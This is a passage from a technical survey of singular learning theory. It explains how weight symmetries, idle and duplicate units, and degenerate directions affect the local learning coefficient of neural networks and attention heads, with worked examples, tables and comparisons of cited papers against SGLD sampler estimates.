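| ReLU unit | multiply incoming weights by c > 0, divide outgoing weights by c | 1 per unit |
| SwiGLU unit | the same for the up and down weights, with the gate fixed | 1 per unit |
| Linear layers joined at width h | invertible h × h matrix and its inverse | h² |
| Query-key product | invertible k × k matrix and its inverse | k² per head |
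| Query-key product with rotary encoding | one rotation and one scale per pair of coordinates | k per head |
| Value-output product | invertible k × k matrix and its inverse | k² per head |
| Batch normalization | multiply a unit's incoming weights by c > 0 | 1 per unit |
| Learned gain before a linear layer | multiply the gain by c, divide the weights that read it by c | 1 per gain |
| RMSNorm throughout a model of width D | rotate the residual stream | D(D − 1)/2 per model |
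| Softmax output layer with n inputs | add the same vector to every class's weights | n |
| Tanh unit | flip the signs of incoming and outgoing weights | 0 |
| Units or heads in one layer | permute them | 0 |

The row for rotary encoding matters for most current language models. Rotary encoding represents token positions by rotating the query and key vectors, which puts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ. Only matrices that commute with all of these rotations still cancel. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that these matrices form a k-dimensional family and that the value-output symmetry keeps its full k² dimensions. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make a model easier to store at low precision, counts only k/2 dimensions for the query-key pair because it leaves out changes of scale. For k = 32, the correct count for the query-key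 pair is 32, compared with 1,024 without rotary encoding.

In some models, several query heads share one key head and one value head. These query heads have a single value-output symmetry, so the k² applies once per value head. A SwiGLU unit multiplies two linear functions of the input after passing one of them through a gate. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that each unit keeps one rescaling symmetry.

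Normalization adds further symmetries. Batch normalization divides each unit's input by its standard deviation over a batch, so a positive factor on the incoming weights cancels without any compensating change elsewhere. Practical implementations add a small constant to the variance, which makes the symmetry only approximate. RMSNorm divides the residual stream, the running sum that every block of a transformer reads from and writes to, by its overall size. *ARO* (2026) uses the fact that this operation commutes with rotations, so rotating everything written to the stream and undoing the rotation in every matrix that reads from it leaves the model's output unchanged. For D = 256, this symmetry has 32,640 dimensions for the whole model, not per layer. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, so only rotations that preserve the all-ones direction remain symmetries, which leaves 32,385 dimensions.

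Permutations have dimension 0 because they only map a minimum to separate points in parameter space. The four-unit network has 24 equivalent points, one for each ordering of its units, and even a neighbourhood containing them all would only multiply the volume by a constant. Two units with identical incoming weights create a flat direction, because one outgoing weight can grow while the other shrinks. This direction comes from the identical weights, not from the permutation that swaps the units.

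### The same λ in fewer coordinates

The weights that a symmetry can reach from w* form the orbit of w*. Suppose the symmetry acts freely near w*, so that every small transformation other than the identity changes w*. The orbit near w* is then a smooth surface with the symmetry's full dimension g. One can choose g coordinates t for position along the orbit and d − g coordinates u for position across it. The loss depends only on u, so by the splitting rule for flat directions, λ is the same whether computed from all d coordinates or from u alone. The ceiling falls from d/2 to (d − g)/2, so the shortfall falls by g/2.

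In the four-unit network, rescaling unit i initially moves the weights in the direction (wᵢ, −aᵢ). This direction is nonzero for all four units, so g = 4.

We can remove the rescalings by fixing a representative of each orbit, which restricts the weights to a slice. For the four-unit network, we can hold the length of each wᵢ at its current value. Each unit then keeps two coordinates, the direction of wᵢ and the outgoing weight aᵢ, so d falls from 12 to 8. Both coordinates affect the output for a live unit, neither does for the dead unit, and only a₄ does for unit 4. In total, five coordinates affect the output, as before, and λ is still 5/2. The shortfall drops from 3.5 to 1.5, and λ/d rises from 0.21 to 0.31.

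A slice has to cut across the orbit. Fixing the outgoing weights instead would do this for units 1, 2 and 3, but not for unit 4, because a₄ = 0 and rescaling does not change it. Holding a₄ at zero would leave the rescaling in place and remove the only weight of that unit that affects the loss. This would give λ = 2, the value for a network without unit 4.

The model can also be written in quantities that the symmetry does not change. A live ReLU unit depends only on u = a·w, and an attention head depends only on its query-key and value-output products. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) rewrites heads in this way and points out that the value-output product has rank at most k. The same limit applies to the query-key product. With D = 256 and k = 32, each product is a 256 × 256 matrix with 65,536 entries, but the matrices of rank 32 form a surface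 of 15,360 dimensions. Letting every entry vary would describe a larger model, with a ceiling of 32,768 on the learning coefficient. Under rotary encoding, W_Q W_Kᵀ does not determine the attention scores, because they depend on W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where the rotation R changes with the distance between tokens.

Invariant quantities can fail to distinguish orbits even where the symmetry moves the point freely. For unit 4, the product a₄·w₄ is zero for every direction of w₄, so many orbits have the same product. If we treated the two components of the product as ordinary coordinates near the direction (2, −1), the loss would be quadratic in both. Unit 4 would then add 1 to λ instead of ½, and the total would be 3. The slice with fixed lengths avoids this error because it keeps the direction of w₄ as a coordinate.

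Subtracting the symmetry dimension g takes the least work. The sampler runs on the original weights as usual, and d − g replaces d in the shortfall or the ratio λ/d. In a model with D = 256, the query and key matrices of a head of width 32 together have 16,384 weights, so the ceiling on λ is 8,192. Subtracting 32² = 1,024 from d lowers the ceiling to 7,680. The same figures apply to the value-output pair. With rotary encoding, only 32 dimensions are subtracted for the query-key pair, so its ceiling is 8,176.

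The table's rows overlap in some networks, so adding them up can count a symmetry twice. In a linear network, for example, the h² dimensions already include the rescaling of every unit. At a particular w*, g is the rank of the matrix whose columns are the directions in which each symmetry starts to move the weights. For a query-key pair, these directions are (W_Q X, −W_K Xᵀ), where X runs over the k² matrices with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0. A rank below the number of columns means that symmetries overlap or that some combination of them leaves w* unchanged.

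### Points that the symmetry leaves in place

The loss (ab)² does not change if we multiply a by c and divide b by c. This symmetry has dimension 1, but it leaves the origin in place for every c. Within the square |a|, |b| ≤ 1, the area where the loss is below ε is

√ε · (4 + 2 log(1/ε))

so the true λ at the origin is 1/2, with multiplicity 2. Now take the slice a = b, which seems a natural way to remove the symmetry. The loss on it is a⁴, which is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so the slice gives λ = 1/4.

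The slice does not account for how the area around each orbit varies. In the quadrant where a and b are positive, let a = s·eᵗ and b = s·e⁻ᵗ, so that s identifies the orbit and t gives the position along it. A small patch has area 2s ds dt, and the factor 2s vanishes at the origin. The loss is s⁴, so the low-loss region is s < ε^(1/4). Integrating 2s up to that limit gives √ε, which restores the exponent 1/2. The range of t inside the square is 2 log(1/s), which produces the logarithm in the area formula.

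*Log canonical threshold of du Val singularities* (Yoshinori Watanabe, 2023) gives the standard formula for such exponents. For a single coordinate s, if the loss behaves like s^p and the volume factor like s^q, then λ = (q + 1)/p. Here p is 4, so λ is 1/2 with the volume factor (q = 1) and 1/4 without it (q = 0). Because λ depends on both, *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) defines the exponent for a loss together with a volume density. Where the symmetry moves the point freely, the volume factor stays between two positive constants, so leaving it out does not change λ.

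Dropping the factor can also make λ too large. One example is a linear unit with n inputs and one output, a·(w·x), with all its weights at zero and a target of zero. If the inputs vary in every direction, the loss is of order a²|w|² and λ is 1/2 for every n. On the slice |a| = |w|, the loss is of order |w|⁴ in n dimensions, which gives λ = n/4. This is too low for one input, correct by coincidence for two, and five times the true value for ten. Weight decay pushes unused weights towards zero, so trained networks may well have units near such points.

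Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but using it would remove the degeneracy that the measurement is meant to detect. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) notes that this prior is zero at singular points and gives λ ≥ d/2 for singular models.

### An exact count for a query-key pair

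In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) calculate λ for the query and key matrices of a single attention head. The head works on graphs and predicts which node each node attends to. A frozen encoder supplies the node features, and only W_Q and W_K can change. A teacher head of the same form provides the labels, so a zero-loss solution exists.

The graphs also have known symmetries, because certain relabellings of the nodes leave a graph unchanged. There are only finitely many of these relabellings, so they add no flat direction and do not change λ. Varadarajan and colleagues use them to split the curvature of the loss into independent blocks. Their results assume that every small change in the product W_Q W_Kᵀ alters the predictions to first order, and the blocks help to check this. When this holds, the loss lies between two positive multiples of the squared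 distance between the product and the teacher's product, so the problem has the same λ as matrix factorization.

Their Theorem 1 covers the case where W_Q and W_K both have full rank k. It states that

λ = (2Dk − k²)/2

with multiplicity 1. Varadarajan and colleagues present the theorem as one of their "explicit reductions in the LLC", which could suggest that removing the symmetry lowers λ. The theorem reduces the dimension, from the 2Dk weights to the 2Dk − k² coordinates that affect the loss. The value it gives is λ itself, exact under the assumption, and it is smaller than Dk, the value at a nondegenerate minimum. Without the assumption, the formula is still an upper bound.

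The volume argument confirms this reading. Near a full-rank solution, the loss is quadratic in 2Dk − k² coordinates and flat in the other k². By the splitting rule, deleting the flat coordinates leaves the exponent at (2Dk − k²)/2. For D = 256 and k = 32, λ is 7,680 both in the original 16,384 weights and in the remaining 15,360 coordinates. Applying the theorem as a correction to an estimated λ would subtract the symmetry twice and give 7,168.

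The assumption can fail in ordinary transformers. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) observes that layer normalization confines its outputs to the plane perpendicular to the all-ones vector. If a head receives these outputs without a learned gain or bias applied to them, the components of W_Q and W_K along that vector never affect an attention score. This frees 2k = 64 weights and lowers λ from 7,680 to 7,648. Varadarajan and colleagues say that the assumption does not follow from the architecture and has to be verified.

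When the product has rank r < k, the failure seen in (ab)² returns on a larger scale. Suppose W_Q and W_K are both zero in k − r of their columns. Any invertible matrix that mixes only those columns leaves the weights in place, so the orbit has dimension k² − (k − r)² instead of k². Theorem 2, which relies on an earlier result by Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe on matrix factorization, gives

λ = ½ · [r(2D − r) + (D − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]

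where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The multiplicity is 2 when k − r is odd and 1 otherwise. Setting D = k = 1 and r = 0 gives λ = 1/2 with multiplicity 2, as for (ab)². For D = 256 and k = 32, the formula gives the following values.

| Rank of the product | Orbit dimension | Ceiling after subtracting it | Half the Hessian's rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 7,680 | 7,680 | 7,680 |
| 31 | 1,023 | 7,680.5 | 7,455.5 | 7,568 |
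| 16 | 768 | 7,808 | 3,968 | 5,856 |
| 0 | 0 | 8,192 | 0 | 3,968 |

At rank 16, subtracting the full 1,024 would put the ceiling 128 too low. Counting the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues would be a larger error, because it would miss 1,888 of the true λ. That part comes from fourth-order terms, as in Muta and Imaizumi's linear network.

Theorem 2 applies where the unused columns are zero in both matrices, and to every point that the symmetry reaches from there. Varadarajan and colleagues do not calculate λ for other weights with the same product, but counting quadratic directions gives it in one such case. If W_Q has full column rank and the product has rank r, zero loss fixes all Dk entries of W_K and places r(D − k) conditions on W_Q, so λ = [Dk + r(D − k)]/2. At rank 16 this is 5,888, compared with 5,856 when the unused columns are zero in both matrices. The two heads compute the same scores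 on every input, but no invertible matrix turns one into the other, because their W_Q matrices have different ranks and multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves rank.

*Symmetries and Singularities* aims to make estimation at scale more accurate and less compute-intensive, but it contains no experiments. It leaves to future work the comparison of its formulas with estimates from SGLD or another sampler. This comparison would be worthwhile because the known values of λ have so far come mainly from deep linear networks, and the paper's model includes a softmax.

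### Effects on the sampler

Flat directions add nothing to the estimate, so removing them cannot correct a threshold γ/(nβ) that is too high. For the four-unit network with nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 100, the quadratic approximation gives an expected estimate of 2.01 when sampling all 12 weights and 1.97 when sampling the 8 coordinates of the slice with fixed lengths. Both are well below the true value of 2.5. The second is lower because the slice crosses the orbits at an angle, which makes the loss slightly shallower along it.

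Fixing a representative does help when comparing networks, because rescaled copies of one network can give different estimates at the same settings. Attention heads have this problem too. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that multiplying W_Q by c and dividing W_K by c scales their gradients in opposite directions, so a sampler takes different steps in two heads that compute the same thing. Converting every head to a common form before sampling avoids this. For a head without rotary encoding, a suitable choice is the balanced form that Varadarajan and colleagues use for the teacher, which takes the singular value decomposition of the product and gives each matrix the square roots of the singular values. If the product has full rank, the only remaining freedom is a rotation, and rotations don't affect how plain SGLD behaves because its noise and its pull are the same in every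 direction. The sampler can then run in all the original weights, and equivalent heads will have the same expected estimate.

Sampling on a slice also prevents the chain from drifting along the orbit. Without the slice, the chain would spread by about 1/√γ in each flat direction, so a query-key pair with 1,024 flat directions would move about 32/√γ, or 3.2 when γ = 100. This is large compared with the combined norm of the two matrices, which is 8 if the weights have a typical size of 1/16. The loss is constant along the orbit, but the curvature across it changes, so a step size that suited the starting point may not suit the weights that the chain reaches.

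Symmetries usually explain only part of a chain's movement. In this example they make up one sixteenth of the query-key dimensions. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) measured how far SGLD chains travelled in a large language model. When the chains sampled the full model, their median final displacement was 4.76 times the root-mean-square size of a weight. At the final checkpoint, the loss rose from 1.379 nats to an average of 10.562. A control run without the loss gradient, with only noise and a very weak pull toward the trained weights, reached 11.594. Movement along a symmetry cannot raise the loss, so removing symmetries would not have kept these chains near the trained weights. A much stronger pull and a smaller step size reduced the median displacement to 0.078.

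Zhao and colleagues describe studies in which removing permutations and sign flips helped samplers explore Bayesian neural networks. Those samplers are meant to cover the whole posterior, so visiting equivalent copies wastes computation. A chain for the LLC starts at one w* and should stay near it, so removing copies elsewhere would help it little.

### Symmetries that hold only at particular weights

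A complete list of the architecture's symmetries can still miss much of the degeneracy. Tran and colleagues give conditions under which two attention layers that compute the same function must be related by the symmetries in the table. For layers without rotary encoding, the matrices of every head must have full rank, and no two heads in a layer may have the same query-key product. Almost all weights satisfy these conditions, but trained weights are not random, and a head with a low-rank product violates the full-rank condition.

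For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that rescalings and permutations are the only symmetries unless two units switch on and off along the same boundary. Units 1 and 2 of the four-unit network are an exception because they share the boundary x₁ = x₂. This adds no flat direction here, because all four components of u₁ and u₂ affect the loss. Deeper networks are less regular, and Zhao and colleagues also report that the number of independent ways to change a ReLU network's function can differ between weights that compute the same function.

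These completeness results cover all possible inputs, whereas the LLC depends on the inputs in the data. Two of unit 3's three free directions exist only because the data lie inside the unit square, and the direction of w₄ is free only because a₄ is zero. These three directions remain after the rescalings are removed, and they account for all of the remaining shortfall of 1.5.

Learned structure remains in the shortfall for the same reason. In episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet called rescaling on its own "a boring technical thing". He is interested in how different regions of parameter space have different symmetries, which reflect different ways of modelling the data. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues find that two heads with the same attention pattern on all the training data can exchange parts of their value vectors, which adds 2k² free directions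 if their value matrices have full rank. For k = 32, that is 2,048 directions, as many as the generic value-output freedom of the two heads combined. Subtracting the generic dimensions leaves these directions in the shortfall, along with those of any idle units.

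## Finding and removing units and directions that do nothing

Subtracting the rescalings leaves a shortfall of 1.5 in the four-unit network, all of it from the two units that contribute nothing to the output. Whether a unit contributes depends on the weights and the data, so such units can't be identified from the architecture alone. Finding them takes a forward and a backward pass. Deleting them is easy but can change λ itself, whereas subtracting a generic symmetry leaves λ unchanged.

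### Recording, deleting and estimating again

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the network on the data that the sampler will use. For every hidden unit, record the activation and the gradient of each output with respect to the unit's preactivation (the number that goes into its ReLU).
2. Average the squares of both quantities over the data, and flag any unit for which either average is zero.
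3. Delete the flagged units with their incoming and outgoing weights, and confirm that the outputs stay the same up to rounding error.
4. Estimate λ again with the same nβ, γ and step size.

The gradients have to be of the outputs rather than the loss, because in a network that fits its data exactly, the gradient of the loss is zero for every unit, including the useful ones. The sample also has to be large, because a unit that is inactive on 1,000 random inputs could still be active on up to 0.3% of the distribution, at 95% confidence.

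For the four-unit network, the recorded averages are as follows.

| Unit | Mean squared activation | Mean squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| 3 (dead) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (disconnected) | 5/8 | 0 |

Unit 4 has the largest activations of the four units, so a search for silent units would miss it. Removing both idle units changes no output, but the two removals affect λ differently.

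| Deleted | d | λ | d/2 − λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Unit 3 | 9 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Unit 4 | 9 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Both | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Removing unit 4 also removes its outgoing weight a₄, the only removed weight that counted towards λ. The function stays the same, but the model class is smaller, and λ depends on which other functions the network could reach through small changes to its weights.

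To find the λ of the original model class without its idle weights, one can delete unit 3 and freeze the incoming weights of unit 4, leaving a₄ free. The network then has d = 7 and λ = 2.5, and the remaining shortfall of 1 from d/2 comes entirely from rescaling the two live units.

The drop of ½ may not be visible in an estimate. With γ = 100 and nβ = 10⁴, deleting unit 4 lowers the expected estimate from 2.01 to 1.88 under the quadratic approximation. This difference of 0.13 is about the standard error of an estimate from 100 independent draws. With nβ = 10⁶, the expected estimate falls from 2.48 to 2.00.

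Many current networks use smooth activations such as GELU, which are never exactly zero over a range of inputs. A GELU unit whose preactivations all lie below −4 has outputs of at most 0.00013 in magnitude. If the unit feeds a single output directly, the curvature of the squared-error loss in its outgoing weight is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸. That weight still counts towards λ, because λ is defined in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, but a sampler's estimate would include half of the weight's contribution only if nβ were about 30 million times γ. In such networks, the flag in step 2 needs a cutoff above zero.

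### Dead units that the sampler switches on

Deleting a dead unit leaves λ unchanged but can change the estimate. The splitting rule assumes that the unit stays dead, but if the pull is weak, the sampler can drift far enough to switch the unit on, which raises the loss. With γ = 1, the pull alone would make at least one of unit 3's incoming weights positive 29% of the time.

The localized posterior makes such points rarer because it penalises the extra loss. If the other units stay fixed, unit 3 adds only about 0.02 to the expected estimate at γ = 1 and nβ = 10⁴. But a thousand such units acting independently would add about 20, which could matter when comparing two large networks. In a deep network, drift in the earlier layers can also make an inactive unit active by changing its inputs.

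The risk that sampling switches on a dead unit depends on how far the unit is from firing, relative to the typical drift of 1/√γ. With γ = 100, a dead unit with incoming weights of −0.1 has the same 29% chance of switching on under the pull as unit 3 has with γ = 1. Deleting exactly dead units before sampling avoids the problem and leaves λ unchanged. If the estimate shifts by more than its sampling error after the deletion, the earlier chain was probably switching some of them on.

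### Duplicate units

A unit can also be redundant because it duplicates another. Suppose unit 4 is a copy of unit 1, with incoming weights (1, −1), and each has an outgoing weight of ½. The network still computes |x₁ − x₂|. Neither copy meets the criteria in step 2, because both fire and both affect the output. Duplicate units have proportional activations on all the data, and they can be merged by adding their outgoing weights.

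Merging the two duplicate units lowers λ by ⅓. Each copy affects the output only through u = a·w, and while both fire on the same inputs, only the sum of their u vectors matters. Lengthening one vector and shortening the other by the same amount therefore leaves the output unchanged. Tilting them in opposite directions by a small angle t separates their boundaries, and the output is wrong by an amount proportional to t in the wedge between them. The wedge's width is also proportional to t, so the mean squared error is proportional to t² · t = t³. The range of t that keeps this error below ε is proportional to ε^(1/3), so the tilt adds ⅓ to λ. The four quadratic directions of the merged network contribute 2, so λ is 7/3 with the duplicate and 2 without it.

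### From units to directions

Idle weights need not belong to an idle unit. A layer can have 100 active units whose activations span only 60 dimensions, and then many combinations of weights have no effect even though every single unit does. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources of such freedom, and derive two of them from the formula for the derivative of an output with respect to one weight. For the weight from unit j to unit i in the next layer, this derivative is

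Jᵢ(x) · fⱼ(x)

where fⱼ is the activation of unit j and Jᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to the preactivation of unit i.

**Dependent activations.** Suppose some combination of a layer's activations, Σ cⱼfⱼ(x), is zero on all the data. The simplest case is a silent unit, whose own activation is always zero. Adding a multiple of the vector c to the weights that lead into any unit of the next layer doesn't change that unit's preactivation, so each dependence gives one flat direction for every unit in the next layer. These directions are flat for changes of any size.

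**Dependent gradients.** If Σ cᵢJᵢ(x) is instead zero on all the data, then changing the weights from any one unit in the layer below to each unit i in proportion to cᵢ leaves the output unchanged to first order. Each dependence therefore gives one such direction for every unit in the layer below. Larger changes may still raise the loss, because the effects cancel only to first order.

A block of s ReLUs that fire on the same inputs and have linearly independent incoming weights has s² free directions, one for each entry of the matrix that mixes their weights. For a single unit, the one free direction is the ordinary rescaling. If a whole layer fires together on every input, it acts as a linear map, and Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that it adds nothing to the effective parameter count.

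### Counting each direction once

The three counts can overlap. If the layer below has low-dimensional activations, some of the s² mixing directions are already included in the count for dependent activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace s with the number of dimensions the block's preactivations span over the data.

The first two counts can also overlap within one weight matrix. Take a matrix from a layer of width n to a layer of width m, with p dependences among the activations and q among the gradients. The number of free directions is

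p·m + q·n − p·q

because p·q directions appear in both counts. With n = m = 512, p = 100 and q = 50, the total is 71,800 instead of 76,800.

For the four-unit network, and for the variant in which unit 4 duplicates unit 1, the counts are as follows.

| | Four-unit network | Variant with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent activations × 1 output | 1 | 2 |
| Dependent gradients × 2 inputs | 4 | 4 |
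| Additional directions from synchronized blocks | 2 | 2 |
| Weights left, out of 12 | 5 | 4 |
| 2λ | 5 | 14/3 |

In the four-unit network, unit 3 is silent, which is the only dependence among the activations, so a₃ is free. The gradients of units 3 and 4 are both zero, so their four incoming weights are also free. The last two free directions are the rescalings of units 1 and 2. The number of remaining directions is five, which equals 2λ exactly.

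Applying the published correction mechanically would count some directions twice. Units 3 and 4 have nonzero preactivations, so each would add a rescaling direction that lies within those already counted. The total would be 9, leaving only 3 weights. It is therefore safer to set aside dead and disconnected units before counting blocks. The correction does matter in the variant, where units 1 and 4 form a synchronized block of two. The block would otherwise add 4 directions, but it adds only 1 because the two units' preactivations are identical and span one dimension.

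A direct check is to compute the rank of the matrix of output derivatives, which has a column for each weight and a row for each combination of input and output. The rank is 5 for the four-unit network and 4 for the variant. This matrix is too large for most networks, but the layer-by-layer count needs only two Gram matrices (tables of average products) per layer, one for the activations and one for the gradients.

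### Eigenvalues close to zero

In a trained network, no eigenvalue of a Gram matrix is exactly zero, so the count needs a cutoff. Bushnaq and colleagues propose choosing a noise scale ε, a change in loss too small to matter, and treating a combination of activations as absent if its root-mean-square size σ is below √ε. Changing a weight on that combination by δ changes the loss by about δ²σ², so if σ is below √ε, the weight can move by 1 or more while the loss changes by less than ε. Each such combination lowers the effective parameter count by the width of the next layer. They leave the choice of ε open but suggest that, for networks trained from several random seeds, it could be about the size of the variance between seeds.

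The activation Gram matrix for the hidden layer of the four-unit network has eigenvalues 0.70, 0.083, 0.012 and 0. There is one dependence with ε = 0.001 and there are two with ε = 0.02.

One can compare the count with a sampled estimate by matching the noise scale ε to the sampler. For a squared-error loss with one output, the weight on a combination of size σ has curvature 2σ², and the sampler's soft threshold is γ/(nβ), so the matching ε is γ/(2nβ), or 0.005 for γ = 100 and nβ = 10⁴.

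Even with matched scales, the layer-by-layer count can keep a direction that barely affects the sampler's estimate. The count keeps the direction with eigenvalue 0.012 because that is above the cutoff of 0.005. But the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the full Hessian is 0.0029, well below the sampler's threshold of 0.01. This eigenvalue is so small because other layers can compensate for changes in one layer, an effect that a single layer's Gram matrix leaves out.

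Rescaling can also change which units fall below the cutoff. Dividing unit 1's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but lowers the unit's mean squared activation from 0.083 to 0.0008. With ε = 0.005, the unit would then be counted as absent, even though it contributes half of the network's output. Bringing all units to a common scale before applying the cutoff avoids this.

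### Why half the Hessian's rank is only a lower bound

At a minimum of the behavioural loss, where the outputs match the original network's, these counts give the rank r of the Hessian. Muta and Imaizumi's splitting lemma writes the loss near such a point as a sum of r squares plus a remainder. Because the point is a minimum, the remainder is never negative, so wherever the loss is below ε, the sum of squares is also below ε. The volume of that region is therefore at most a constant times ε^(r/2), which implies that λ is at least r/2.

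The remainder can make λ larger than r/2. In the variant with a duplicate, r/2 is 2 but λ is 7/3, because the opposite tilt has zero curvature but raises the loss as t³. This tilt is one of the four directions in the count for dependent gradients, so that count can include a direction that is not free. Bushnaq and colleagues mention two general causes: directions in which the loss grows as a fourth power, and sets of minima that cross themselves.

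A lower bound is still useful for checking estimates, because most errors in the settings make an estimate too low. The four-unit network's Hessian has rank 5, so λ must be at least 2.5. The expected estimate of 2.01 at γ = 100 and nβ = 10⁴ is therefore too low.

### Measuring how degenerate a direction is

A rank separates directions with curvature from those without it, but does not distinguish a flat direction from one in which the loss rises slowly. Three papers from 2026 try to measure the difference directly. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, assigns each direction an order k, defined by how the divergence between the network's predictions and the true distribution grows with distance t:

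K(t) ≈ c · t^(2k)

An ordinary quadratic direction has k = 1. These papers call a direction "dead" if the Fisher information along it, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to weight changes, falls to zero at the minimum. This use of "dead" does not refer to dead ReLU units. Near a smooth set of solutions with one direction of order k and m other quadratic directions crossing the set, Shirodkar gives λ = 1/(2k) + m/2. The duplicate fits the same pattern with 2k = 3. ReLU's corner makes this fractional order possible, but the theory for smooth models excludes it.

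*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) measures this at a single set of weights. A detector first proposes a direction from the small eigenvalues of a layer's activation and gradient matrices, which are similar to those in the count above. The method then moves the weights along that direction in 16 steps of increasing size t and records the Fisher information, which should grow as t^(2k−2). The slope on a log-log plot gives k. The results fall into four main types.

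| Type | What it is | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Node-death | a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights have all shrunk to zero | 2 for ReLU and GELU, 3 for squared ReLU |
| Depth singularity | a component of a deep linear network that has vanished in every layer | the number of layers |
| Unit overlap | two identical units, moved apart | 2 for the smooth activations tested |
| Gauge | a symmetry, such as rescaling | none, because the loss stays flat |

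Some symmetries follow a curved path, so a straight line along the tangent leaves it. The slope then looks the same as for a direction of order 2, and only the size of the Fisher information distinguishes the symmetry from such a direction. In one vision transformer, the Fisher information was about a million times smaller along the query-key symmetry than along a direction that mattered.

Neither idle unit in the four-unit network is a node-death in this sense, because unit 3 has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights and unit 4 has nonzero incoming weights. Their free directions are flat, and a₄ is an ordinary direction of order 1.

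The measured orders agreed with theory where the answer was known in advance. Constructed node-deaths had measured orders of 2, 3 and 4 for GELU, squared ReLU and cubed ReLU, and trained linear networks with 3, 4 and 5 layers had measured orders of 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. A vision transformer trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes had node-deaths of the predicted order, but they were spread over combinations of units, so inspecting units one at a time would have missed them. DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer that Shirodkar fine-tuned on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, had no node-deaths. In every block, even the unit with the smallest weights had a combined norm of at least 0.44 times the block's median. The method cannot find a kind of degeneracy for which it has no detector.

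An order also does not give a dead unit's contribution to λ. In a node-death, the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, so the loss behaves like (ab)². The line a = b again suggests ¼, but the true λ is ½. Shirodkar reports the same mismatch for deep linear networks with one unit per layer and uses a separate rule to combine the orders. This rule reproduced the known λ in twelve simple models but failed for wide linear networks, whose solution sets cross in more complicated ways.

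### Comparisons with sampled estimates

*Measuring Dead Directions* compares sampled LLCs for trained networks with several quantities that take little compute. One is a census, which starts from half the number of hidden units and subtracts ½ − 1/(2k) for each dead unit. Shirodkar applied it to 18 checkpoints of transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The sampler converged to a positive value for 11 of the checkpoints, which came from seven distinct models. Across those seven models, the rank correlation between the census and the sampled LLC was 0.71.

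Most of that agreement reflects a difference between two optimizers. Five of the models were trained with an optimizer that Shirodkar designed to respect weight symmetries, and had 17 to 106 dead units. The other two were trained with Muon, a recent optimizer for matrix-shaped weights, and had 508 and 721. Both measures ranked the five above the two, but the rank correlation among the five is only 0.2. The absolute values also differ widely, since the census is about 8,000 and the sampled LLCs are between 42 and 151. The census can distinguish networks with very different numbers of dead units, but it does not estimate λ.

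A second quantity is the effective dimension, ½ Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + γ), where the hᵢ are eigenvalues of an approximate Fisher matrix. Across seven optimizers, its rank correlation with the sampled LLC was 0.82 for the feedforward block and 0.79 for the attention block, each sampled with the other weights fixed. The correlation for a plain count of the rank was only 0.29. The effective dimension has the same form as the sampler's soft threshold on curvature, so its closer match is expected. This match supports the view that sampled estimates count directions with enough curvature, but does not show that either the effective dimension or the sampled LLC is close to λ.

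In one result from this group, an idle component produced a very low LLC. In the models from one optimizer, the scale factor in front of the feedforward block had collapsed to 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the block received the same input whatever the data. Its sampled LLC was 0.4, compared with 17 to 756 for the other optimizers, although validation accuracy across the group was between 98% and 100%. The low value reflected a block that was switched off rather than a simple learned computation. Recording the spread of the block's inputs was enough to find this.

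The sampler failed when Shirodkar restricted it to one dead unit, returning negative estimates at every setting. A unit contributes at most a few halves to the learning coefficient, so a small error in the baseline loss, once multiplied by nβ, can be larger than the unit's whole contribution. Comparing estimates before and after deleting many units at once is more likely to give a measurable difference.

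Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, use the smallest eigenvalues of activation and gradient matrices instead of sampling. In 14 linear models with known λ between 9 and 25, three such measures had rank correlations with λ of 0.89 to 0.98 in absolute value. They acknowledge that the product of the hidden width and the rank of the target correlates just as well, at 0.99, so this test is only a basic check. The sampled LLC recovered 99% of λ on average, but they had calibrated the sampler against the known values.

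The more demanding test was whether the product of a linear network's nonzero gradient eigenvalues can be used to count missing dimensions of rank, which the smallest eigenvalue alone cannot do. As the network approaches a solution that is missing r dimensions, the logarithm of this product should change r times as fast as when one dimension is missing. The measured ratios were 2.0, 3.1 and 4.0 for r = 2, 3 and 4.

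They also measured 101 transformers of four widths that had learned modular addition. The spectral readings varied strongly with width, but the sampled LLC did not, even with nine times as much sampling. The true λ is unknown for these networks, so this difference does not favour either method. All the networks had learned the same task, so a measure of learned structure might stay constant as width changes.

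### An upper bound for surplus units

The Hessian's rank can show that an estimate is too low, and for some networks with one hidden layer, a recent theorem can show that an estimate is too high. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) considers networks with N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs, where the learned function needs only H* of the hidden units. The S = H − H* surplus units have all their weights at zero. The activation function must be analytic and equal zero at zero, which includes tanh but excludes ReLU. The inputs must also vary enough that certain functions of them are linearly independent.

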